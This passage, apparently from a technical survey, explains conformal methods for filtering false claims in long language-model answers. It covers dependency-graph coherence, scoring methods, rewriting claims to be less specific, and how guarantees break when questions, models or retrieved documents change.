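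They tested the method on simulated data, job placements, molecules and sensor readings from a space shuttle, but not on claims from language models. In one experiment, the user required the filter to select at least 10 percent of the molecules. The new method always did, while ordinary conformal selection with a matching fixed level often selected too few. The larger selections had a higher FDR on this dataset. On the job and shuttle data, picking a Benjamini-Hochberg level after the fact raised the average ratio above 1, so the stated error rates were too low. Using half the calibration data to choose the level and the other half to run the test kept the ratio below 1, but often selected too few cases on the shuttle data. The simultaneous limits of Song and colleagues were also reliable but looser than the new estimates.

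## Claims that rest on other claims

Claims can depend on each other logically as well as tend to be false together. Suppose a model's diagnosis is that a patient's kidneys are failing and that the usual dose of a drug would therefore be too high. If the filter removes the claim about the kidneys, the claim about the dose may still be true, but a doctor can no longer see why. E-values and corrections for correlated errors don't solve this problem, because the remaining claims may all be true.

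### A conclusion without its premise

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from mathematics. The problem asks for the smallest real number x at which √((x − 3)² − (x − 8)²) is defined. GPT-4's solution included these steps:

1. The expression under the root can't be negative.
2. So (x − 3)² − (x − 8)² ≥ 0.
3. This factors into (x − 3 + x − 8)(x − 3 − (x − 8)) ≥ 0.
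4. That simplifies to (2x − 11) × 5 ≥ 0.
5. The smallest such x is 11/2.

All five steps are true. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which scores each claim separately, removed step 4 and kept the rest. The result counts as a success for conformal factuality, but the answer now appears without the step it was derived from. A reader can recover this step by redoing the algebra, but if it had been false, there would be no valid step to recover and the conclusion would have no support.

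### Keeping only supported claims

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. A list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, the claims before it, and an agreed body of knowledge. They deliberately leave "deduced" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a professional mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

To apply this standard, a language model draws a dependency graph of the answer, with an arrow from one claim to another whenever the second relies on the first. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims. The filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps all of that claim's ancestors.

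Suppose the five steps form a simple chain, with invented scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. At a threshold of 0.75, step 4 fails. Step 5 scores above the threshold but depends on step 4, so the filter removes it too and returns the first three steps. At a threshold of 0.60, the filter returns all five. An answer with n claims has at most n + 1 such candidate outputs, including the empty one.

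The basic score is Mohri and Hashimoto's count of how often a claim recurs. An alternative averages a claim's own score with the median score of the claims that rely on it. Step 4's score would then rise from 0.60 to (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70, because the model usually reaches the conclusion that depends on it.

Calibration works as in conformal factuality, but with candidate outputs in place of single claims. For each calibration answer, the developer lowers the threshold until a candidate is no longer coherently factual and records the score at which that happens. Ranking these scores gives a cut-off with the guarantee

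P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α.

One could also run the ordinary filter first and then delete every claim with a missing ancestor. The outputs are sound if the graph is right, but they are correct more often than the target requires, so the method removes more claims than necessary.

### Results on mathematical problems

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's answers to problems from the MATH collection, with about 50 labelled examples. It achieved coherent factuality in 90 percent of answers while keeping close to 80 percent of the claims, and in 85 percent of answers while keeping nearly 90 percent. The claim-by-claim filter missed its targets for coherent factuality. Assuming that every step relies on all earlier ones removes the need for a graph, but this approach kept fewer claims at most of the target levels.

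The coherent outputs were also easier to check. When GPT-4o checked outputs where the two methods differed, it wrongly reported errors in 17 percent of the coherent ones and 32 percent of the others. But the coherent outputs were no more complete. At the 90 percent target, 64 percent of each method's error-free outputs contained the correct final answer.

Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, which shows how often the answer itself is lost. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, they applied the same rule to Qwen-Flash's solutions to 12,500 MATH problems. They also tried a version that relaxes the threshold for outputs that keep a larger share of the solution.

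| Target | Rule | Outputs with no bad step | Claims kept | Final claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rubin-Toles and colleagues | 90.4% | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| 90% | Relaxed for longer outputs | 89.9% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| 95% | Rubin-Toles and colleagues | 96.4% | 56.2% | 37.0% |
| 95% | Relaxed for longer outputs | 95.0% | 62.1% | 78.4% |

Without any filter, 81.3 percent of the solutions had no bad step. The original rule raised that figure to 90 percent but removed the final claim, usually the one the user wanted, in about a third of problems. The relaxed version removes it far less often. But it estimates the adjustment from the same answers that set the cut-off, so the exact guarantee no longer applies, and it uses the benchmark's difficulty ratings, which ordinary questions don't have. A judge model supplied all the labels, and Bao and colleagues warn that the guarantee is relative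 to those labels, not to mathematical truth.

### Where the graph comes from

All of this depends on a usable graph. Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared the first ten graphs from GPT-4o with ideal graphs they drew by hand. The two differed by 1.8 edits on average, and all ten met the theory's conditions for a graph. Graphs from Llama-3.1-70B differed by 10.7 edits, and only four in ten met the conditions. GPT-4o also did poorly on long answers such as biographies, where its graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which claims end up relying on themselves. This is probably because most facts about a person's life aren't deduced from one another.

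An extra arrow makes the filter remove a claim that doesn't depend on its supposed premise, while a missing arrow lets the filter keep a conclusion without the premise it does depend on, which is the failure the method is supposed to prevent.

Missing arrows are fairly common. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o found 90 percent of the premises in solutions to MATH problems, and 69 percent of the premises it named were correct. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding each premise and its misses are independent, it finds every premise in a ten-premise derivation only 35 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found 97 percent of the premises, which would raise that to 74 percent. Both models are from 2024, so current ones should do better.

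*Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) tests what a step relies on by substituting one predicate for another in the premises and checking whether later steps change. On 50 logic puzzles with GPT-4o, this identified dependencies with an F1 score of 0.81, against 0.34 for a method based on consistency between answers. It found all 150 dependencies that determined a step's predicate. The 33 it missed were all premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". A plain comparison of the text scored 0.79, so most of the gain over the consistency method didn't require the more elaborate test.

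How much a bad graph harms the guarantee depends on how people label the calibration answers. If they read each candidate output and judge whether it holds together, the lower bound of 1 − α needs no assumption about the graph. A poor graph then produces poor candidates, and the filter keeps less. It is faster to label each claim once, assuming its ancestors are true, and to accept any candidate that includes all its claims' ancestors and no bad claim. With these labels, a missing arrow also corrupts the calibration, because an unsupported conclusion counts as a success. On the MATH problems, calibrating with the faster labels still gave the intended success rates when people judged the outputs directly.

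Some arrows that logic doesn't require were useful. GPT-4o often linked one false claim to another, which the ideal graphs don't do. In a comparison on ten problems, the filter kept more claims with GPT-4o's graphs than with the ideal ones.

### Correcting steps as the model writes

Removing a bad step leaves a gap, so one could ask the model for a correct replacement instead. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, built a system for scientific problems that checks each step as it appears. It looks for known violations of physical laws, asks a language model to assess the step, and compares the text with the equations and images. The step's risk is the worst of the three results. If the risk is too high, the system discards the step and has the model continue from the steps that passed. It then selects the final output using a dependency graph and a calibrated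 filter, much like those of Rubin-Toles and colleagues.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1 percent correctly and scored 91.7 percent on a measure of scientific validity. GPT-4 answered 45.8 percent correctly and scored 76.8 percent on validity. The system took about two attempts, 16 checks and 53 seconds per problem.

This improvement is hard to credit to the method. The system ran on Doubao, so some of its gain over GPT-4 may come from the change of model. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 49.8 percent on PhyX and 71.2 percent on MATH, where the system scored 48.9 percent. Removing the dependency graph raised the system's accuracy on PhyX to 53.1 percent and its validity to 92.1 percent.

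Mo and colleagues prove that all steps before the first detected violation are sound, but they assume that any step that passes the checks is correct. Real checks miss some errors, and each retry gives a wrong step another chance to pass. Suppose a question is so hard that the model gets a step wrong on every attempt, and the checks independently miss 10 percent of wrong steps. Over five attempts, the chance that a wrong step passes is 41 percent. Calibration can account for this only if the calibration answers went through the same checks and retries.

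### One error or six?

Suppose the Marrowby biography is longer and draws five conclusions from the false claim that Marrowby was born in Trieste:

- Marrowby was born on the Adriatic coast.
- Marrowby was born in what is now Italy.
- Marrowby was born more than 300 kilometres from Vienna.
- Marrowby left the coast to study.
- Marrowby was born a subject of the Habsburg emperor.

If the real birthplace is Graz, the first four are false. The last one is true, since Graz was also under Habsburg rule in 1871, but the argument for it is bad. Mukherjee and colleagues call steps like these accumulation errors, meaning that the reasoning is valid but a premise is wrong. If the filter keeps all six claims along with 14 true claims that don't rest on others, the FDP depends on what counts as an error.

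| What counts as an error | Errors | Claims counted | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim without sound support | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Any claim that is false | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Only the original mistake | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Only the original mistake, leaving out all conclusions | 1 | 15 | 6.7% |

A reader who will act on individual claims should want the FDR to count five errors, because each false conclusion can mislead separately. A reader who needs to follow the argument should want it to count six. Counting only the original mistake is useful to someone improving the model, since correcting it would fix everything. But it is then misleading to keep all 20 claims in the denominator, because true conclusions lower the error rate while false ones are not counted as errors.

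Model judges also often miss inherited errors. On incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o recognised only 13 percent of accumulation errors when it saw the whole solution so far. It recognised 45 percent when it checked each step against its premises and traced mistakes through the graph. A developer whose judge misses inherited errors may come close to counting an original error and those that follow from it as one, without having chosen to.

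Removing unsupported claims can also break an FDR guarantee that held beforehand. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, studied researchers who run the Benjamini-Hochberg rule and then report only some of the discoveries. In a toy example, keeping just the most specific discoveries doubled the FDP from 1/6 to 1/3. If an answer has 40 claims and 20 of them have p-values of at most 0.05, the rule's estimate of the FDP is 40 × 0.05/20, or 10 percent. If eight of the 20 are then removed because they have lost a premise, the estimate for the remaining 12 is 40 × 0.05/12, or 16.7 percent.

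Their remedy, Focused BH, uses the number of claims left after this removal in the estimate and picks the largest p-value cut-off that still meets the target. The proof allows positively dependent p-values (the PRDS condition), provided that lowering p-values or passing more claims to the removal step never reduces the number that survive it. Bogomolov and Nandi (2025), in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*, note that keeping a claim only if all its ancestors are kept satisfies this for any graph. Positive dependence remains a doubtful assumption for claims in one argument, but limiting the chance of any false claim does not require it.

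A related method, from *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Loper, Lei and colleagues, 2019), gains power by using the logical links in the graph to adjust the evidence for each hypothesis. It requires that a true claim always has true premises, and the claim about the Habsburg emperor violates this requirement. The requirement would hold if the null hypothesis were that a claim lacks sound support, because a soundly supported claim must have soundly supported premises.

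### When a model rewrites what is left

The model that merges the retained claims into prose can also introduce new errors. "Marrowby studied in Vienna" and "Marrowby collected alpine mosses" might become "In Vienna, Marrowby learned to collect alpine mosses", which adds a claim that nobody scored. A missing premise makes such errors more likely, because it leaves a gap that the model may fill with an unsupported connection.

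Removing a claim can mislead readers even if the model adds nothing. Suppose the original answer said that the university chose Marrowby for a professorship and that the ministry blocked the appointment. If only the first claim remains, readers will conclude that Marrowby became a professor. The dependency graph doesn't prevent this, because the first claim doesn't rely on the second.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues measured something close to this risk. They gave filtered solutions back to a GPT model to complete, and counted a result as correct only if all the new claims and reasoning were correct. When the model had no filtered solution to start from, 28 percent of answers contained an error.

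| Target error rate of the filter | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after claim-by-claim filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

Even with coherent filtering, the completed solutions contained errors twice as often as the strictest target allowed. With claim-by-claim filtering, the strictest target produced the worst completions, probably because it left the most gaps. Asking a model to complete a solution encourages it to add material, so a model that only has to join sentences should introduce fewer errors.

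A developer can bound the damage with simple addition:

P(error in the final text) ≤ P(false claim in the retained list) + P(merging adds an error).

If the filter limits the first probability to 10 percent and merging adds an error to 3 percent of texts, at most 13 percent of final texts contain an error. To estimate the second probability, the developer can split a sample of merged texts into claims again and look for any that the retained list doesn't support. This check won't find misleading omissions. To cover those too, the developer could calibrate on the merged text, with people labelling the version produced at each threshold. They would have to read up to eight versions of the original Marrowby biography, but the ranking argument would then cover whatever the merging model does, as long as the labellers count a misleading omission as an error.

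## How many true claims survive the filter

A filter that removes every claim satisfies every guarantee described so far, so developers have to measure usefulness separately. The share of claims kept varies widely. Cherian and colleagues' learned score kept 39 percent of medical claims at a 90 percent target. At a 95 percent target, the systems tested by Rehman and Yeh and those tested in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* kept between 4 and 43 percent.

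Power, the most obvious measure, is the share of true claims that the filter keeps. It doesn't capture whether those claims answer the user's question. A user who asked for Marrowby's year of birth gains little if the filter keeps only seven other true claims. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the share of filtered answers that still have enough correct information to answer the question. They also calculate this share for only the answers that had enough information before filtering, which separates losses caused by the filter from the model's own failures.

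### The limit set by the score

Let π be the share of claims that are false before filtering. Suppose the filter keeps a fraction f of the false claims and a fraction t of the true ones, so t is the power over all answers together. Then

pooled error rate = πf / (πf + (1 − π)t).

For this to be at most α, we need

f/t ≤ [α/(1 − α)] / [π/(1 − π)].

The right-hand side is the highest odds of a false claim that the user will tolerate after filtering, divided by the odds before filtering. With π = 0.30 and α = 0.10, it is 0.26, so false claims must survive at most 0.26 times as often as true ones. A filter that keeps 80 percent of the true claims can keep at most 21 percent of the false ones.

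A model with π = 0.05 meets the 10 percent target without any filtering. But if its users want a 1 percent target (α = 0.01), the ratio has to be 0.19, which is stricter than in the first case even though the model makes a sixth as many errors.

No calibration method can get around this limit, because calibration only sets the threshold. The score determines whether any threshold achieves the required ratio, and at what power. The table shows the power for scores of different quality, assuming that the scores of true and false claims follow normal curves of equal width. Ranking accuracy (AUROC) is the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one.

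| Ranking accuracy | Power at π = 0.30, α = 0.10 | Power at π = 0.05, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 41% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 78% |

Raising the ranking accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 more than triples the power, so a more accurate score usually helps far more than a more sophisticated calibration method.

The Gemini biographies from Bouchard and colleagues fit this calculation well. Their best scores had a ranking accuracy of about 0.80, and removing the lower-scoring half of the claims cut the error rate from 28 to about 10 percent. The filter therefore kept roughly 18 percent of the false claims and 62 percent of the true ones, close to the 60 percent power that the normal curves predict.

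### The errors that better models still make

A more accurate model has a smaller π, which makes any fixed target easier to meet. But the errors that remain may be harder to detect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 extra samples. They gave short science and trivia questions to Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common.

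Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH problems, the chance of a match rose from 30 to 49 percent. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems they got wrong in more than half of their attempts fell by a factor of 2.7. Both studies used short answers from open models, so claims in long answers may behave differently.

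Undetectable errors put a floor under the error rate. Let u be the share of all claims that are false but score just like true ones. Even if the filter removes every other false claim, the pooled error rate is still

u / (u + 1 − π).

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true, 200 are errors that vary between samples, and 100 are errors the model always repeats. If repeated errors score like true claims, the best a filter can do is remove the 200 varying errors, which leaves 100 errors among 800 claims, or 12.5 percent. No threshold can meet a 10 percent target without removing every claim. If a better model produces 950 true claims and 50 repeated errors, its output meets the 10 percent target unfiltered, but filtering can't get the error rate below 5 percent. In practice, repeated errors may even score higher than typical true claims, in which case a stricter threshold raises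 the error rate.

### Which scores work best

Bouchard and colleagues compared several scores on answers from five models, two of them from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. The simplest is the entailment score described earlier, which compares each claim with new answers to the same prompt. Graph-based scores use a network that links the claims from all the answers to the answers that entail them, and claims with a more central position score higher. A third method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how consistent the answers are. The last score is the model's stated confidence. The ranges in the table run from the worst to the best of the five models.

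| Score | Ranking accuracy, biographies | Ranking accuracy, science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Best graph-based score | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Best question-based score | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

The simple entailment score is therefore a good default. With ten new answers and 25 claims, it takes about 11 extra model calls, compared with 31 for the graph and 176 for the questions. Five new answers work almost as well as ten. Questions fail partly because many have several right answers. To check whether the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor, the system might ask for her profession. "Comedian" and "writer" would also be correct, so inconsistent answers wouldn't indicate an error.

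Chen and colleagues found that, for answers with a reference text, small entailment models matched or outperformed confidence scores from language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

Internal signals look stronger still. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and convert it to a probability. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had a ranking accuracy of 0.87, or 0.90 when small trainable adapters were added to the model, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. Going by the normal curves, a gap that large could mean keeping most of the true claims instead of about a fifth.

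These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Bouchard and colleagues, because the probes score names, dates and citations instead of claims. Claude assigned the labels using web search, and a human annotator agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50. Probes require access to the model's activations, so outside users can't apply them to closed models.

Repeated errors change the comparison considerably. Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of score on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to science questions, separating errors that varied between samples from those that stayed the same.

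| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples, but it was worse than guessing on errors that repeated. Adding a second model helped because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also made it consistently in only 9.6 percent of cases. A developer who can only sample from a closed model should at least have another company's model check the claims that appear in every sample.

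Scores can also reverse their meaning. In Althoubi's experiments, a high probability for the final answer predicted that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right with reasoning off and wrong with reasoning on. A developer who turns on reasoning should therefore retest the score as well as recalibrate the threshold.

### Making a claim less specific

Deleting a doubtful claim also deletes whatever is true in it. If a model isn't sure whether Marrowby was born in Trieste or Graz, it could instead say that she was born in Austria-Hungary, which included both cities.

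In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed a calibrated way to make answers to short questions less specific. Their system samples 100 answers, groups those with the same meaning and starts with the most common group. It then adds the groups closest in meaning in batches, and GPT-4o writes a claim that describes the set at each stage. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the most specific answer was Kiev, and a vaguer one was "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

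Jiang and colleagues use Learn Then Test to choose how many sampled answers the set must cover, so that the error rate of the rewritten claims is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration data. They use this method because a vaguer description isn't always safer, since GPT-4o sometimes writes one that doesn't match its set. In a small manual check, 81 percent of the answers that an annotator thought a description allowed were in its set, and the descriptions allowed 91 percent of the answers in their sets.

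On SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, the measured accuracy closely followed the guaranteed level. When both methods backed off by the same percentage, rewriting was much more accurate than declining to answer the least certain questions. By giving less specific answers, Llama-3-8B could beat GPT-4o, which gets 38 percent of these questions right. That comparison favors the smaller model because vague claims are easier to get right, and its answers became steadily less informative as accuracy rose.

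Rewriting never deletes a claim, so the share of rewritten claims that are false is also the pooled error rate. The method would therefore control this rate in long answers if the calibration claims came from similar answers. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model to rewrite the claims in biographies, which raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. But they calibrated the confidence levels on short questions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the biographies.

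*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method designed for long answers. The model writes several increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim, rates its confidence in each version, and keeps the most specific one whose confidence is above a threshold. If no version passes, the model deletes the claim.

They measure how much information a claim c contains by how many people (or other entities) it could describe:

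I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit c) / log(number of all entities of that type).

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, 20,313 of them born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" a value of 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" therefore keeps about 70 percent of the information that deleting the claim would lose. Without such a measure, a system could meet any target by replacing every claim with "Marrowby was a person".

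Goren and colleagues compared rewriting with deletion on five models by plotting the error rate against the information retained. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the area under this curve was 36 percent smaller with rewriting. The average reduction was 21 percent for biographies and 13 percent for LongFact. They also calibrated the threshold so that the error rate is at most α + ε with a chosen probability. Over repeated random splits, the error rate averaged close to the target but varied between runs. The calibration pools individual claims, so clustered errors may make it less reliable than expected from the number of claims.

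The score still determines which claims the system rewrites. At a threshold of 0.50, the system would keep Marrowby's false birthplace, which scores 0.90, and rewrite the true claim that she died in 1940. But a strict threshold removes less information when the system makes doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. At 0.92, "born in Trieste" could become "born in Austria-Hungary" and "studied in Vienna" could become "studied in Austria", which would make both claims true and informative.

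### Sampling from a calibrated distribution

Choosing among whole answers is another way to avoid deleting claims. Emmenegger and colleagues sample 20 answers and discard those whose claim scores have a low product. They treat this as sampling from a posterior, which is the language model's distribution over answers conditioned on a high score.

The chance of returning an answer with a false claim can rise as the threshold gets stricter, if a correct answer drops out before an incorrect one. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore make this risk monotone, in the same way as for the FDP, and then apply conformal risk control. If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that the returned answer includes a false claim is then at most α, which is the conformal factuality guarantee. The guarantee is exact when the system picks from a fixed number of sampled answers, as in their experiments.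 For draws from the model's full distribution, it holds only in the limit of many samples.

The starting weight of "I don't know" strongly affects the results. With a weight of 0.1, if only one of the 20 answers passes, the system still returns "I don't know" 69 percent of the time. Lowering the weight to 0.01 reduces this to 17 percent, but it also raises the chance of returning the surviving answer from 31 to 83 percent, even if that answer is false. Calibration then has to compensate with a stricter threshold.

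In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, sampling's answers, excluding refusals, had substantially more claims than answers from a claim-by-claim filter at the same target, and a similar share of the claims was true. The filter tends to remove something from every answer, while sampling mostly refuses hard questions and leaves answers to easy ones at full length. But sampling requires the system to write and score 20 answers for each question, and calibration requires labels for all of them.

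### Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them

The simplest alternative is to show the whole answer and mark the claims the filter would have removed. The filter's guarantee then applies unchanged to the unmarked claims. If the filter has an FDR of at most 10 percent, so do they.

Marking doubtful claims instead of removing them is attractive because filters remove so many true claims. In the Gemini biographies, about 55 percent of the claims in the lower-scoring half were true. If these claims stay in the text with a warning, readers can look up the ones that matter, and conclusions keep their premises. Marking also avoids having a model rewrite the remaining text, which could introduce new errors.

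Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered text sounds more confident and hides the model's uncertainty, which could lead readers to trust the remaining errors. Their software therefore reports the original answer, the score of every claim and whether the filter kept it. In a legal example, Obeso and colleagues highlight doubtful words in yellow, with a stronger colour for a higher probability of error and none below 0.4. Since the probe works while the model writes, the highlighting could appear immediately.

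A mark should mean something specific. Most raw scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so they are poorly suited to this, but a developer could use labelled answers to report that, for example, 55 percent of past claims with this mark were true. The guarantee doesn't protect readers who ignore the marks, so marking suits a doctor who will check the doubtful claims better than a patient who may act on any sentence. Marking also can't help with false claims that have high confidence scores. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule from the earlier example would mark Marrowby's field guide, medal and year of death, but not the false birthplace.

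## When questions, models or retrieved documents change

Developers usually keep using a calibrated filter after users start asking about new topics, the provider replaces the model, or someone adds documents to the collection that the model searches. Any of these changes can break the exchangeability that the guarantees require, and the filtered answers will not show that this has happened.

### What has to stay the same

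Retrieval doesn't break exchangeability by itself, even if the search is poor or the system searches several times. But the developer has to freeze the whole system: the document collection, the number of documents retrieved, the prompts, the model, the decomposer and the scoring method. The system then turns every question into an answer, a list of claims and their scores by the same procedure, so exchangeable questions give exchangeable results. A system that searches the live web can't be fully frozen, because web pages change between calibration and use.

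The simplest failure occurs when the mix of topics changes. In the earlier example, the filter succeeded for 95 percent of answers about famous people, 70 percent of those about obscure people and 90 percent overall. If the share of questions about obscure people rises from a fifth to half, the overall rate falls to 82.5 percent, even though the filter and its success rate for each group stay the same.

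A better model can also break the guarantee. Suppose that 60 percent of the old model's answers contain a false claim, and that in one sixth of those a false claim scores above the cut-off. The filter then fails for 10 percent of answers. The new model makes errors in only 40 percent of its answers, but they are harder to detect, and in two fifths of those answers a false claim scores above the cut-off. The failure rate rises to 16 percent. A new decomposer can have a similar effect. If it writes shorter claims, other answers will probably entail them more often, so their scores will rise and the old cut-off will be too low.

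The damage is limited if only some questions change. Suppose a share ε of the new questions is unlike anything in the calibration set, while the rest come from the same source as before. At worst, the filter fails on every unfamiliar question, so

failure rate ≤ (1 − ε) × α + ε.

If the target level is 0.10 and 5 percent of questions are unfamiliar, at most 14.5 percent of answers fail. The same bound holds for the FDR, because an answer's FDP never exceeds 1.

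Recalibrating after each change would restore the guarantee, but a new model writes new answers, so the old labels are no longer useful. Labelling 99 new answers would take about 100 hours at the pace of the students who checked claims for *HalluHard*.

### Scoring claims by the documents behind them

When a system retrieves documents, the filter can use them to score claims. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, introduced a method called Conformal-RAG, which combines conformal factuality with such a score:

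score(c) = the largest value of sim(question, d) × sim(c, d) over the retrieved documents d,

or zero if all the values are negative. Here sim is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two texts, which is close to 1 when they are about the same thing. Suppose an encyclopedia entry has a similarity of 0.8 to the question about Marrowby and 0.7 to the claim about mosses. The product is 0.56. An article on alpine mosses might be closer to the claim, at 0.9, but further from the question, at 0.4, for a product of 0.36. The claim's score is then 0.56.

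The score is the largest product, so retrieving more documents can only raise it. A developer who goes from five documents to ten without recalibrating therefore makes the filter more lenient for any given claim.

Feng and colleagues tested Conformal-RAG on biographies, two sets of Wikipedia questions and a set of medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims using reference answers. At an 85 percent target, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9 percent of the biography claims, while conformal factuality with the model's own confidence scores removed 86.8 percent. Both methods met their targets on average. With a separate threshold for each of the five parts of the medical set, both also came close to the target in every part.

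Part of this gap probably comes from better answers rather than from the score. Feng and colleagues note that a model with documents makes few false claims before filtering, so at lower targets the filter can keep almost every claim.

The score measures relevance, which is only loosely related to truth. When a user asked how soon one can take Tylenol after a cocktail, the answer correctly claimed that no exact waiting time exists. That claim scored only 0.231, so the filter removed it even at a 75 percent target, where the cut-off was 0.257. The filter could also keep a false claim, which is more worrying. "Marrowby was born in Trieste" is worded almost exactly like "Marrowby was born in Graz", so both may have nearly the same similarity to a document that gives Graz as the birthplace.

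### When the document itself is wrong

Suppose the collection includes an old obituary that wrongly says Marrowby was born in Trieste. The retriever finds it, the model repeats the claim, and the claim scores well because it closely matches a relevant document. If the null hypothesis is that the documents don't support the claim, then keeping the false birthplace doesn't count as an error, and the filter still meets its target.

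Labels based on truth would count a claim copied from a wrong document as a failure. The calibrated cut-off then accounts for wrong documents, provided they are as common in use as in calibration. But such a claim gets the same score as one copied from a correct document, so the filter can't remove one without the other. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the labelling model was given both the reference answer and the retrieved documents, and had to choose between them when they disagreed.

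A developer who controls only unsupported claims can still bound the false ones:

P(a false claim remains) ≤ P(an unsupported claim remains) + P(a retained claim rests on a wrong document).

If at most 10 percent of answers contain an unsupported claim after filtering, and errors in the documents lead to false claims in another 4 percent, then at most 14 percent of answers contain a false claim. To estimate the 4 percent, people would have to check a sample of retained claims against sources outside the collection.

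### Searching in several rounds

Some questions need more than one search. To find out which river flows through the city where Marrowby studied, a system first has to find that the city is Vienna and then look up its river. A mistake in the first search can make every later step wrong. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applied the Conformal-RAG score to a system that searched up to three times, with a model rewriting the query after each round. The experiment used 60 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, wrote the answers.

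Without a filter, 55.6 to 76.0 percent of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and collection. At the 95 percent target, the filter raised this to between 95.8 and 97.2 percent, counting empty answers as successes, but it kept very little.

| Model and questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
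| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

At the 90 percent target, the filter removed fewer claims, keeping 19.7 to 60.3 percent of them and leaving at least one claim in 32.0 to 78.0 percent of answers. Multiple searches may not explain the losses. When Llama searched only once on HotpotQA, the filter kept 11.1 percent of claims at the 95 percent target, about as few as with several searches.

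The small calibration set explains some of the loss. With 30 calibration questions and a 95 percent target, the usual rule sets the cut-off at the largest of the 30 safe thresholds, so one calibration answer with a high-scoring unsupported claim determines how much the filter removes from every new answer. With 299 calibration answers, the cut-off would be the 285th smallest threshold, and 14 answers could have thresholds above it.

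The same arithmetic predicts a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8 percent, which is the probability that a new answer's safe threshold is at or below the largest of 30 others. The measured rates lie on both sides of this number. This agreement is weak evidence that the filter would work in practice, because splitting a fixed set of questions at random makes the two halves exchangeable. The average success rate over many splits therefore has to be close to 96.8 percent for any score and any labels. The same limitation applies to the random splits that most papers on conformal factuality report. To find out whether a guarantee holds in real use, developers have to calibrate on earlier questions and test on later ones, or calibrate on one topic and test on another.

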